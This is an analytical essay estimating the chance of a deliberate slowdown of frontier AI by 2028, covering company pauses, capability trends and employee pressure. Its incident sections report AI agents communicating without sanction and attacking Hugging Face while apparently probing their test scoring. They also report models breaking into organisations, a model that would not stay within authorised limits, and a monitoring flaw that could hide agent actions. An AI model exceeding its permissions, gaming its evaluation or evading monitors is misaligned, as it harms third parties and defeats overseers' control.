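# The Probability of a Deliberate Slowdown of Frontier AI by 2028

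## What would count as deliberately slowing frontier AI by 2028?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do that work. In the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) that set a record for capability between September 2024 and June 2026. They came from only three of these companies: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model in the same data, came out in July 2026, about five months after the trend of record-setting models had passed its level of capability.

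In pretraining, the first stage of building a frontier model, the model learns basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this stage as the most expensive and time-consuming. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards it for doing them well. Both stages can raise capability, so a rule that limited only pretraining would still let companies improve their models through RL. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many planned laws assumed that progress comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI has since found that progress sped up after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into RL.

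The pace of AI development became a public issue mostly because AI models now help build AI models. This is called recursive self-improvement, a term with a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet". In the loose sense, AI models help people build more capable models, which then speed up the next round, and this has plainly begun. In 2021 Anthropic's staff wrote their code themselves. Anthropic reports that AI agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. According to the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times.

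In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development (covered in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The statement did not call for a slowdown now, but Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for one that September. He and others want to slow the building of stronger models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before.

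### Four acts and one result

The word "slowdown" covers some events that are much harder to bring about than others, so it helps to separate four acts of restraint from their intended result.

The easiest act is a *company delay*, in which one developer postpones or stops some training, or a release, for safety reasons. Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026, is a clear case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic is moving pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). No incident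 forced the decision. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are following them. Reassigning staff would alone fall just short of a company delay, because a company can do that and still keep every training date.

In a *joint industry limit*, several leading developers follow the same restriction on building more capable models. It would count if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each agreed to start no larger training run until outside experts had approved its safeguards, and then kept to it, with or without a signed document. Developers came close in September 2026. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call. Altman also promised to match Anthropic in admitting embedded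 evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. This doesn't count as a joint limit, because neither endorsing a restriction nor letting evaluators observe a training run restricts it.

A *binding national limit* is a law or order that can forbid or delay frontier training in one country. An act of Congress would qualify if it let a regulator delay a training run until the developer's security passed inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for backing steps like embedded evaluators, but the accord does not qualify because it is voluntary. A statute that only let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model, a power that Amodei's own proposal includes, would be binding but still would not qualify. The company could train the model and use it internally to develop the next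 one, which is the activity that worries people most.

An *international limit* requires an agreement that restricts frontier training in at least the United States and China. An agreement between the two governments to cap the computing power of new training runs and let each other check compliance would count. The incident-reporting hotline that the White House arranged with China in September 2026 does not count, and neither would a treaty between only the United States and its allies.

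A *measurable slowdown* is a fall in the rate of frontier progress that observers can trace to deliberate restraint. If progress halved because the leading companies had postponed their largest training runs for safety reasons, and dated records showed this, it would qualify. A similar fall caused by new data centres opening late wouldn't qualify, and neither would a sincere six-month delay at one company while a rival advanced the frontier on schedule.

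A single "probability of a slowdown" is nearly meaningless unless it specifies the kind of slowdown. A company delay has already happened, so a forecaster who counts it should answer nearly 100 percent. Another forecaster might count only an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which both governments' positions make harder to reach. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that the US president says slowing down would let China catch up, and that China's foreign ministry dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. The two forecasters could give very different numbers while agreeing about what is likely to happen. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never lower than the chance of the most likely one, so "some kind of slowdown" is nearly certain if company delays count. Adding the separate chances together would also be wrong,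 because the events overlap. An effective agreement with China, for instance, would probably require a binding limit in the US.

### Pausing, pacing and running short

A pause is a complete stop to a stated activity for a period. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while development continues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his second essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His company has nevertheless paused the pretraining of one model, which is consistent with his position because a short pause in one activity can help pace development as a whole. The word "pause" is therefore unclear unless it comes with what stops, who stops it and for how long. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues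 that Amodei's objection about authoritarian states getting ahead seems to concern a pause by Americans alone, and that he hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party.

A waiting period is a purer example of pacing. According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait slows the cycle of using each model to help build the next, without requiring any training run to stop.

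Delaying a model's release is also different from delaying its training. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, customers had to wait, but the model already existed and its developers could learn from it. The delay announced in November affects training instead. Anthropic released new versions of its products that month, and any gap in releases will come later, when the postponed model would have been ready. OpenAI also delayed training in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in RL training on models intended for deployment and says the company's largest planned run was on hold.

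Frontier AI could also slow without anyone choosing it. Chips, electricity or investors' money could run short. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that unknown bottlenecks may emerge. The article also mentions Amdahl's law, the principle that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If coding takes half the time in a research project and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI progress levels off in 2027, this effect might be the only cause.

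### How large a slowdown would have to be

The most convenient measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark results for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Globaia explains in the notes to its chart of the index that the method estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

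Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its more recent estimate, based on data as of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

These figures let us quantify the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain 28 points over 2027 and 2028. Gaining one extra year would mean reaching the end of 2028 with the models otherwise expected at the end of 2027. The frontier would then gain only 14 points over the two years, or 7 points a year. The field moved at roughly that speed in 2023, when few people thought progress was slow.

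The later restraint starts, the lower the required rate. If $T$ years remain and the goal is to gain $d$ years, a trend of $r$ points a year must drop to $r(T-d)/T$. To gain one year, the rate must drop to 7 points a year if restraint starts in January 2027, about 4.7 if it starts in July 2027, and zero if it starts in January 2028. Gaining two years would require a complete halt throughout 2027 and 2028.

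By the same formula, a six-week delay would be too small to see in the data. If every leading developer lost six weeks during those two years and never made them up, average progress would fall from 14 points a year to about 13.2, a total loss of 1.6 points. Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, but its 90 percent interval for the next record-setting model is about 10 points wide, from 166.2 to 176.4. A full year's delay would leave a gap of 14 points by the end of 2028, which should be visible. Even a gap that size would need careful interpretation, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. Epoch also dates models by their release, so companies could flatten the curve by holding back finished models while training continued as before.

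### What would have happened otherwise

Attributing a fall to restraint requires knowing what would have happened without it, and outsiders mostly don't know that. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the run it delayed, and nobody outside will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of 26 October provides some corroboration, since it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes that there was some delay. Its effect on progress is less clear, because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and Amodei concedes that this research will make up part of the lost time.

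The baseline is also changing. If automated research would have raised the ECI's growth to 28 points a year and restraint held it at 14, that would be a large deliberate slowdown, but Epoch's chart would still show a straight line. METR's estimate of 1.9 is for the speed of research inside one company and may not translate proportionally to the index, but it makes this example more plausible than it would have been in 2024. The best remedy is probably for companies to date their training plans and file them with embedded evaluators before anyone decides to change them.

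### Who is pushing, and how long they have

Pressure for restraint comes from policy campaigners and from AI company staff. Campaigners try to persuade voters and legislators, and can mainly hope to win a binding national limit and, through governments, an international one. Staff press their employers, who need them and compete to hire them, so their natural targets are company delays and a joint limit. Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton both left Anthropic with public warnings shortly before Amodei's September essay. The timing is only suggestive, since Amodei gives two other reasons for his change of mind: the acceleration of AI research, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

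The two routes could reinforce each other. Employees know what happens inside the companies and can tell legislators that campaigners didn't invent the danger. A law would remove the main reason companies give for not acting on their employees' worries. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The staff statement already combined the two routes, since the nonprofits Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise it and it made its demand to the US government.

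The time left for a slowdown depends on what "by 2028" means. At the start of December 2026, about 25 months remained if the deadline is 31 December 2028, but only 13 if a slowdown must happen before 1 January 2028. Under the earlier deadline, a one-year delay would require frontier progress to stop altogether throughout 2027. Both dates fall within Donald Trump's term, which runs until January 2029, so a binding limit passed by Congress would need either his consent or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

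## What have AI companies already delayed or paused, and did progress slow?

Of the four acts of restraint, only company delays have happened so far, and they became common in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each postponed training or a release, citing safety. Most of the training pauses were short. OpenAI's two pauses in RL training totaled about 25 days, and the longest training delay of known length, at Anthropic, lasted six weeks or more. Meanwhile, frontier AI kept advancing at about the rate Epoch AI's trend implied.

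### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training on several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI later explained in its technical report that one of them drove the July attack on Hugging Face. In many of the training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), the company had not given its agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but they communicated anyway. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored.

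The agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face noticed first, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that it detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own AI was responsible. OpenAI was already monitoring its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

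### OpenAI's summer pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, while staff tested and strengthened the training environments.

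OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer. The run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the end of the hold to 28 August. The delay was therefore at least ten days, and perhaps several weeks, depending on when the run would otherwise have started. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

OpenAI was also responding to early tests, which suggested that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's own safety policy. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that this was possible and imposed stricter monitoring on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insists its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That is believable for the stricter monitoring of Astra, but the first halt was plainly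 a reaction. The two-week pause covered models meant for customers as well as the research model that had caused the trouble.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that it uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run a model, rather than to adjust its weights). With a fixed number of chips, that means about 17 percent less of the monitored work gets done. A two-week pause takes up only about 4 percent of a year, while the monitoring continues after training resumes. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI can buy more chips and much of its work doesn't need this monitoring.

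### September's pause and the shelved model

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI contained the incident and then stopped training its most capable models. The stop also covered evaluations and any inference in which those models used tools, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by the Press Trust of India that month. This was the broadest stop any leading developer announced that year.

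OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think training was still paused.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs before it restarted training, and it alone judged that 11 days were enough. It says the exercise found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including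 one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

By then OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned a public release in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Unlike the training pauses, this decision had no obvious end, since OpenAI gave up the release altogether. It may not have delayed OpenAI much, since in late October thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic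 Files Its S-1*.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first and longest delay of the year was to Mythos, which it held back from February to June. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public. The company was worried about what other people could do with the model and was not responding to an incident. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that the decision had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

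The summer pauses followed incidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports further details from the company's later share prospectus. Four models had reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours because an error had left a test environment connected to the internet. One changed settings on another organisation's system and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

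Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier RL environments. Fortune (2026) describes a several-week pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than the measures in the prospectus. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet specific security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Such criteria are a better basis for ending a pause than a fixed date, though Anthropic still decided whether each team had met them.

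The six-week delay is the only one of the year known to have postponed pretraining, and Amodei says it did not follow an incident. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with their progress by January. The company has used part of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

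Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the staff who moved to safety and security work came mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, and that some of the colleagues now following them are senior technical leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to the prospectus, so the 100 or more people in the latest transfer are about 2 percent of staff. They probably matter more than that to capability research, because most employees of a company that size do not train models.

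Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has paused the general release of new models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Amodei calls the delays costly. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company kept updating its top models.

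### What a 14-day wait can do

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, unlike the other measures, is meant to recur with each model that advances the frontier. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

At present the wait probably slows research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the old one makes it 1.7 times as fast. Two weeks with the old model would then set research back about a day and a half. The delay grows with the gap between the two models. If a later model raised the speed from 4 times to 8 times, a 14-day wait would set research back 7 days, and a 90-day wait 45 days. These speeds are only illustrations, but they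 show that the rule would slow a runaway cycle of self-improvement far more than it slows today's research.

A longer wait would also conflict with Anthropic's business plan. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The exemption for safety work is another difficulty, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic for not promising a log of which jobs used the new model or an outside check on the 14 days.

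### Meta, Google and the whole list

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a security test. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

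Google had a similar incident. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. Twelve days later it announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first, so a serious incident evidently does not force a company to announce a pause.

| Company | What it held back | When | How long | Stated reason | Source |
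|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | About 4 months | Danger of the model in public hands; no incident | *Same Song, New Ticker* |
| OpenAI | RL training of models meant for deployment | Disclosed 18 August | 2 weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | At least 10 days | The same | OpenAI; *Path to Astra* |
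| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL environments | Summer | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | NDTV; Fortune |
| Meta | Launch of Muse | Disclosed by 15 September | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | ETV Bharat |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | ANI |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | KTVU |
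| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks | Higher safety standard; no incident | Reuters |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one | Disclosed 30 November | Open | Safeguards not ready | Reuters; Scripps News |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | To slow self-improvement; no incident | Reuters |
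| Anthropic | Work of staff moved to safety and security | August and November | Open | Break-ins in August; higher standard in November | Axios; Mathur |

The training pauses that followed incidents lasted from 11 days to several weeks and ended once the company believed it had repaired the fault. An incident gives staff a specific problem to fix, and once they fix it, the reason for pausing is gone. After the attack on Hugging Face, which was frightening, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks. The two longest delays of known length, Mythos and the pretraining run, did not follow incidents. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern is evidence against the common expectation that a frightening accident would by itself produce a long halt.

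### Did the frontier slow?

The leading companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

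Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 167, which shows no slowdown when compared with either Epoch's trend line or GPT-5's score. The trend line, which Epoch drew without Astra, reaches 170 at the start of 2027. Working back from there puts it at about 165.4 on the day Astra came out, so Astra was slightly above the trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the frontier rose by nearly 16 points a year between the two models.

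A slowdown from these delays would be hard to detect in the scores, because ordinary variation between models is larger than the effect of either delay described here. A six-week delay is worth only about 1.6 points, and Astra happened to score that far above the trend line. If OpenAI had never made up any of the 25 days of its two RL pauses, it would have lost just under 1 point.

The loss at the frontier can also be smaller than the loss at the company that stops. Suppose that a leading developer delays training by $d$ weeks, makes up a share $m$ of the lost time through other research, and is $g$ weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival carries on as before, the frontier loses

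$$L = 0.27 \times \min\big(g,\ (1-m)\,d\big)$$

points, where 0.27 is the trend's weekly gain. With a six-week delay, no catching up and a lead of at least six weeks, this gives the full 1.6 points. If smaller research recovers a third of the time, the company loses four weeks. If its lead is only three weeks, the rival then overtakes it, and the frontier loses three weeks, or 0.8 points. A delay by a company that is not in the lead costs the frontier nothing, at least at first.

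Anthropic's pretraining delay could matter more than most because the company may well have been ahead when it chose to wait. In late October, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the race between companies, where six weeks can decide who is first, even if a delay that short barely shows on a chart of the whole frontier.

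When one company pauses, customers can still get a better model from a rival, as happened in September. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at the top of the index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, with 53 points each. By 29 September, while OpenAI's most capable models were idle, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's pause began, so this is not evidence that Anthropic sped up in response.

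METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that progress did not slow. Its researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, overlapping with the summer pauses. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. The true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A comparison with the previous year also cannot isolate the effect of a few weeks in August. But if the pace has doubled, the summer's pauses were small compared with the acceleration. A doubled pace would also make delays more valuable. At 28 points a year, a six-week delay would be worth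 3.2 points.

The largest effect may still be to come, since any gap left by Anthropic's postponed run will appear in the data only in 2027.

### Whether outsiders can check

Nearly all the dates in the table come from the companies themselves. This matters most for the pretraining delay, because Anthropic had never published the original date. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic could fake such a pause by describing a normal gap between pretraining runs as a safety measure. The company might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

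The best reply is Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), because investors can sue over important false statements in it. Anthropic was also about to sell $81 billion of shares, so it had little reason to invent bad news. The prospectus lists the delay among the risks to Anthropic's business and warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

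The filing date also makes Anthropic's explanation more credible. Anthropic filed on 26 October, before pretraining was due to begin, so it did not come up with a flattering explanation after missing the date. It could still have known in October that the run would not be ready in time for ordinary technical reasons.

The prospectus supports some parts of Amodei's account better than others. According to NDTV, it says the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and Anthropic's intellectual property from theft. The essay five weeks later gives better alignment as a second main purpose. A company might protect trade secrets for purely commercial reasons, so the alignment work most needs independent confirmation, but the prospectus supports it least. The legal threat also does less to deter a company from exaggerating a delay, because shareholders have much less cause to sue over a delay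 that turns out shorter than advertised than over a hidden problem that lowers the share price. None of this answers Archimedes, because a delay can be real while the chips stay busy with other training, which would mean a high value of $m$ in the formula above.

Investors did not appear to treat the delay as a serious cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of Amodei's essay, but the rise is hard to interpret because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 tended to come close to a product launch or a financing event, but acknowledges that it cannot prove anyone timed them.

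Embedded evaluators could settle much of this if companies let them see the training schedules. METR's staff were inside Anthropic when it filed the prospectus, but it is doubtful that evaluators get to see those schedules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

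The remaining check on the pause is the employees. Jacob Young, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, expects someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used a public pause as cover for racing ahead. More than 100 people are leaving their teams for safety work, and they and their former colleagues will know whether pretraining was delayed until January.

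## Can employees make an AI company slow down?

Employees can make a company more likely to delay, but there is no public evidence that they have forced a delay yet. In 2026 more than a thousand employees signed a statement about slowing AI, but they addressed it to the US government, and some of their executives signed it too. OpenAI's staff did force the company to reverse a major decision in 2023, but that decision was the dismissal of its chief executive. Employees' power will probably shrink before the end of 2028, because AI is taking over much of the work they could refuse to do.

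### What it takes to move a training date

A large training run needs chips, prepared data, working code, engineers to monitor it and an executive's approval. Employees can postpone it only by making executives unwilling or unable to start it.

An open letter can slow a company only by making its executives unwilling to continue at the same pace. Signing is easy, so the signers have to persuade executives of something they didn't already believe or credibly threaten something worse, such as a walkout. Refusing to work is more direct, but the company must be unable to replace those who refuse in the weeks before a training run, and their colleagues must decline to fill in for them. The specialists who keep thousands of chips working together are one example of people who would be hard to replace in that time. Resigning removes one person's labour for good, but it also ends that person's say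 in internal arguments about the schedule.

Whether disclosure slows a company depends on what outsiders can do with the information. A regulator who hears from an employee needs legal power to hold up training, and no US regulator clearly has it. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026, but those models had already been trained (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A press story has to alarm customers, investors or legislators enough that they pressure the company. Discouraging recruits takes longer still, because a researcher who turns down a job today mostly affects models the company would train a year or more later.

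### A request to Washington

In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees made a single request of the US government, to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI itself. They explain on the statement's website that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier (Pacing the Frontier, 2026).

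The signers did not ask their employers to pause or delay anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signers he had talked to don't want a pause but do want the option of one later. The signers also disagree, as The Decoder points out. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. People with such different views could sign a request for tools, but they probably couldn't have agreed to demand that a company postpone a particular training run.

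The list grew quickly at first, then slowly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures. The count was 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison, a software developer, wrote about it, and it later reached 1,386. So about three-quarters of the people who joined after the first day did so within five days, well before the September incidents. The organisers may have stopped looking for signatures, so the slow growth since then is weak evidence of current opinion.

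Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Only 18 came from everywhere else, including xAI and the Chinese developers. Anthropic had fewer than 5,300 employees in July, so at least 10 percent of its staff signed. OpenAI's July headcount is less certain, but if it was 5,000, between 6 and 7 percent signed. At Google and Meta, about 0.1 percent of the workforce signed, though most people at those companies have nothing to do with frontier models.

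These percentages understate how important the signers are. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer, and at least five other employees who list pretraining as their job, among them the leads for pretraining systems and pretraining data. OpenAI would struggle to start a large training run if those people refused to take part. But signing doesn't mean they would refuse, and nearly a quarter of the first-day signers stayed anonymous even though the request was mild.

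Executives had proposed much the same thing before their staff did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. Anthropic had published a similar statement a week earlier. Altman later said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the staff statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies endorsed the staff statement within about a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

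The signers were therefore supporting a policy that their employers already had. Researchers may still have talked their executives into that policy over the preceding years, and the executives would now find it more embarrassing to drop. The statement also gave legislators something to cite. New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support a week later (*STATEMENT*, 2026). But a company that wants the same rules for everyone can sincerely endorse the statement without delaying any of its own training runs.

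### Resigning and talking to the press

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement, went much further six weeks later and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested pacing agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some capability work.

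Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), so he could not profit by making the company's technology sound powerful. That makes his warning more credible. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. A regulator can't do much with that worry, because he didn't identify any rule that the company broke.

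Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*). Coxon had no formal authority, but he drew a public admission from a senior colleague and gave a senator a new argument. His resignation itself removed only one of about 5,000 employees.

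Earlier resignations did not slow the field. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) cites an Axios count of at least ten people, several of them executives, who had left leading AI companies over serious safety concerns by June 2025. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that more left or spoke out in February 2026. Yet Epoch AI's index rose faster after April 2024 than before.

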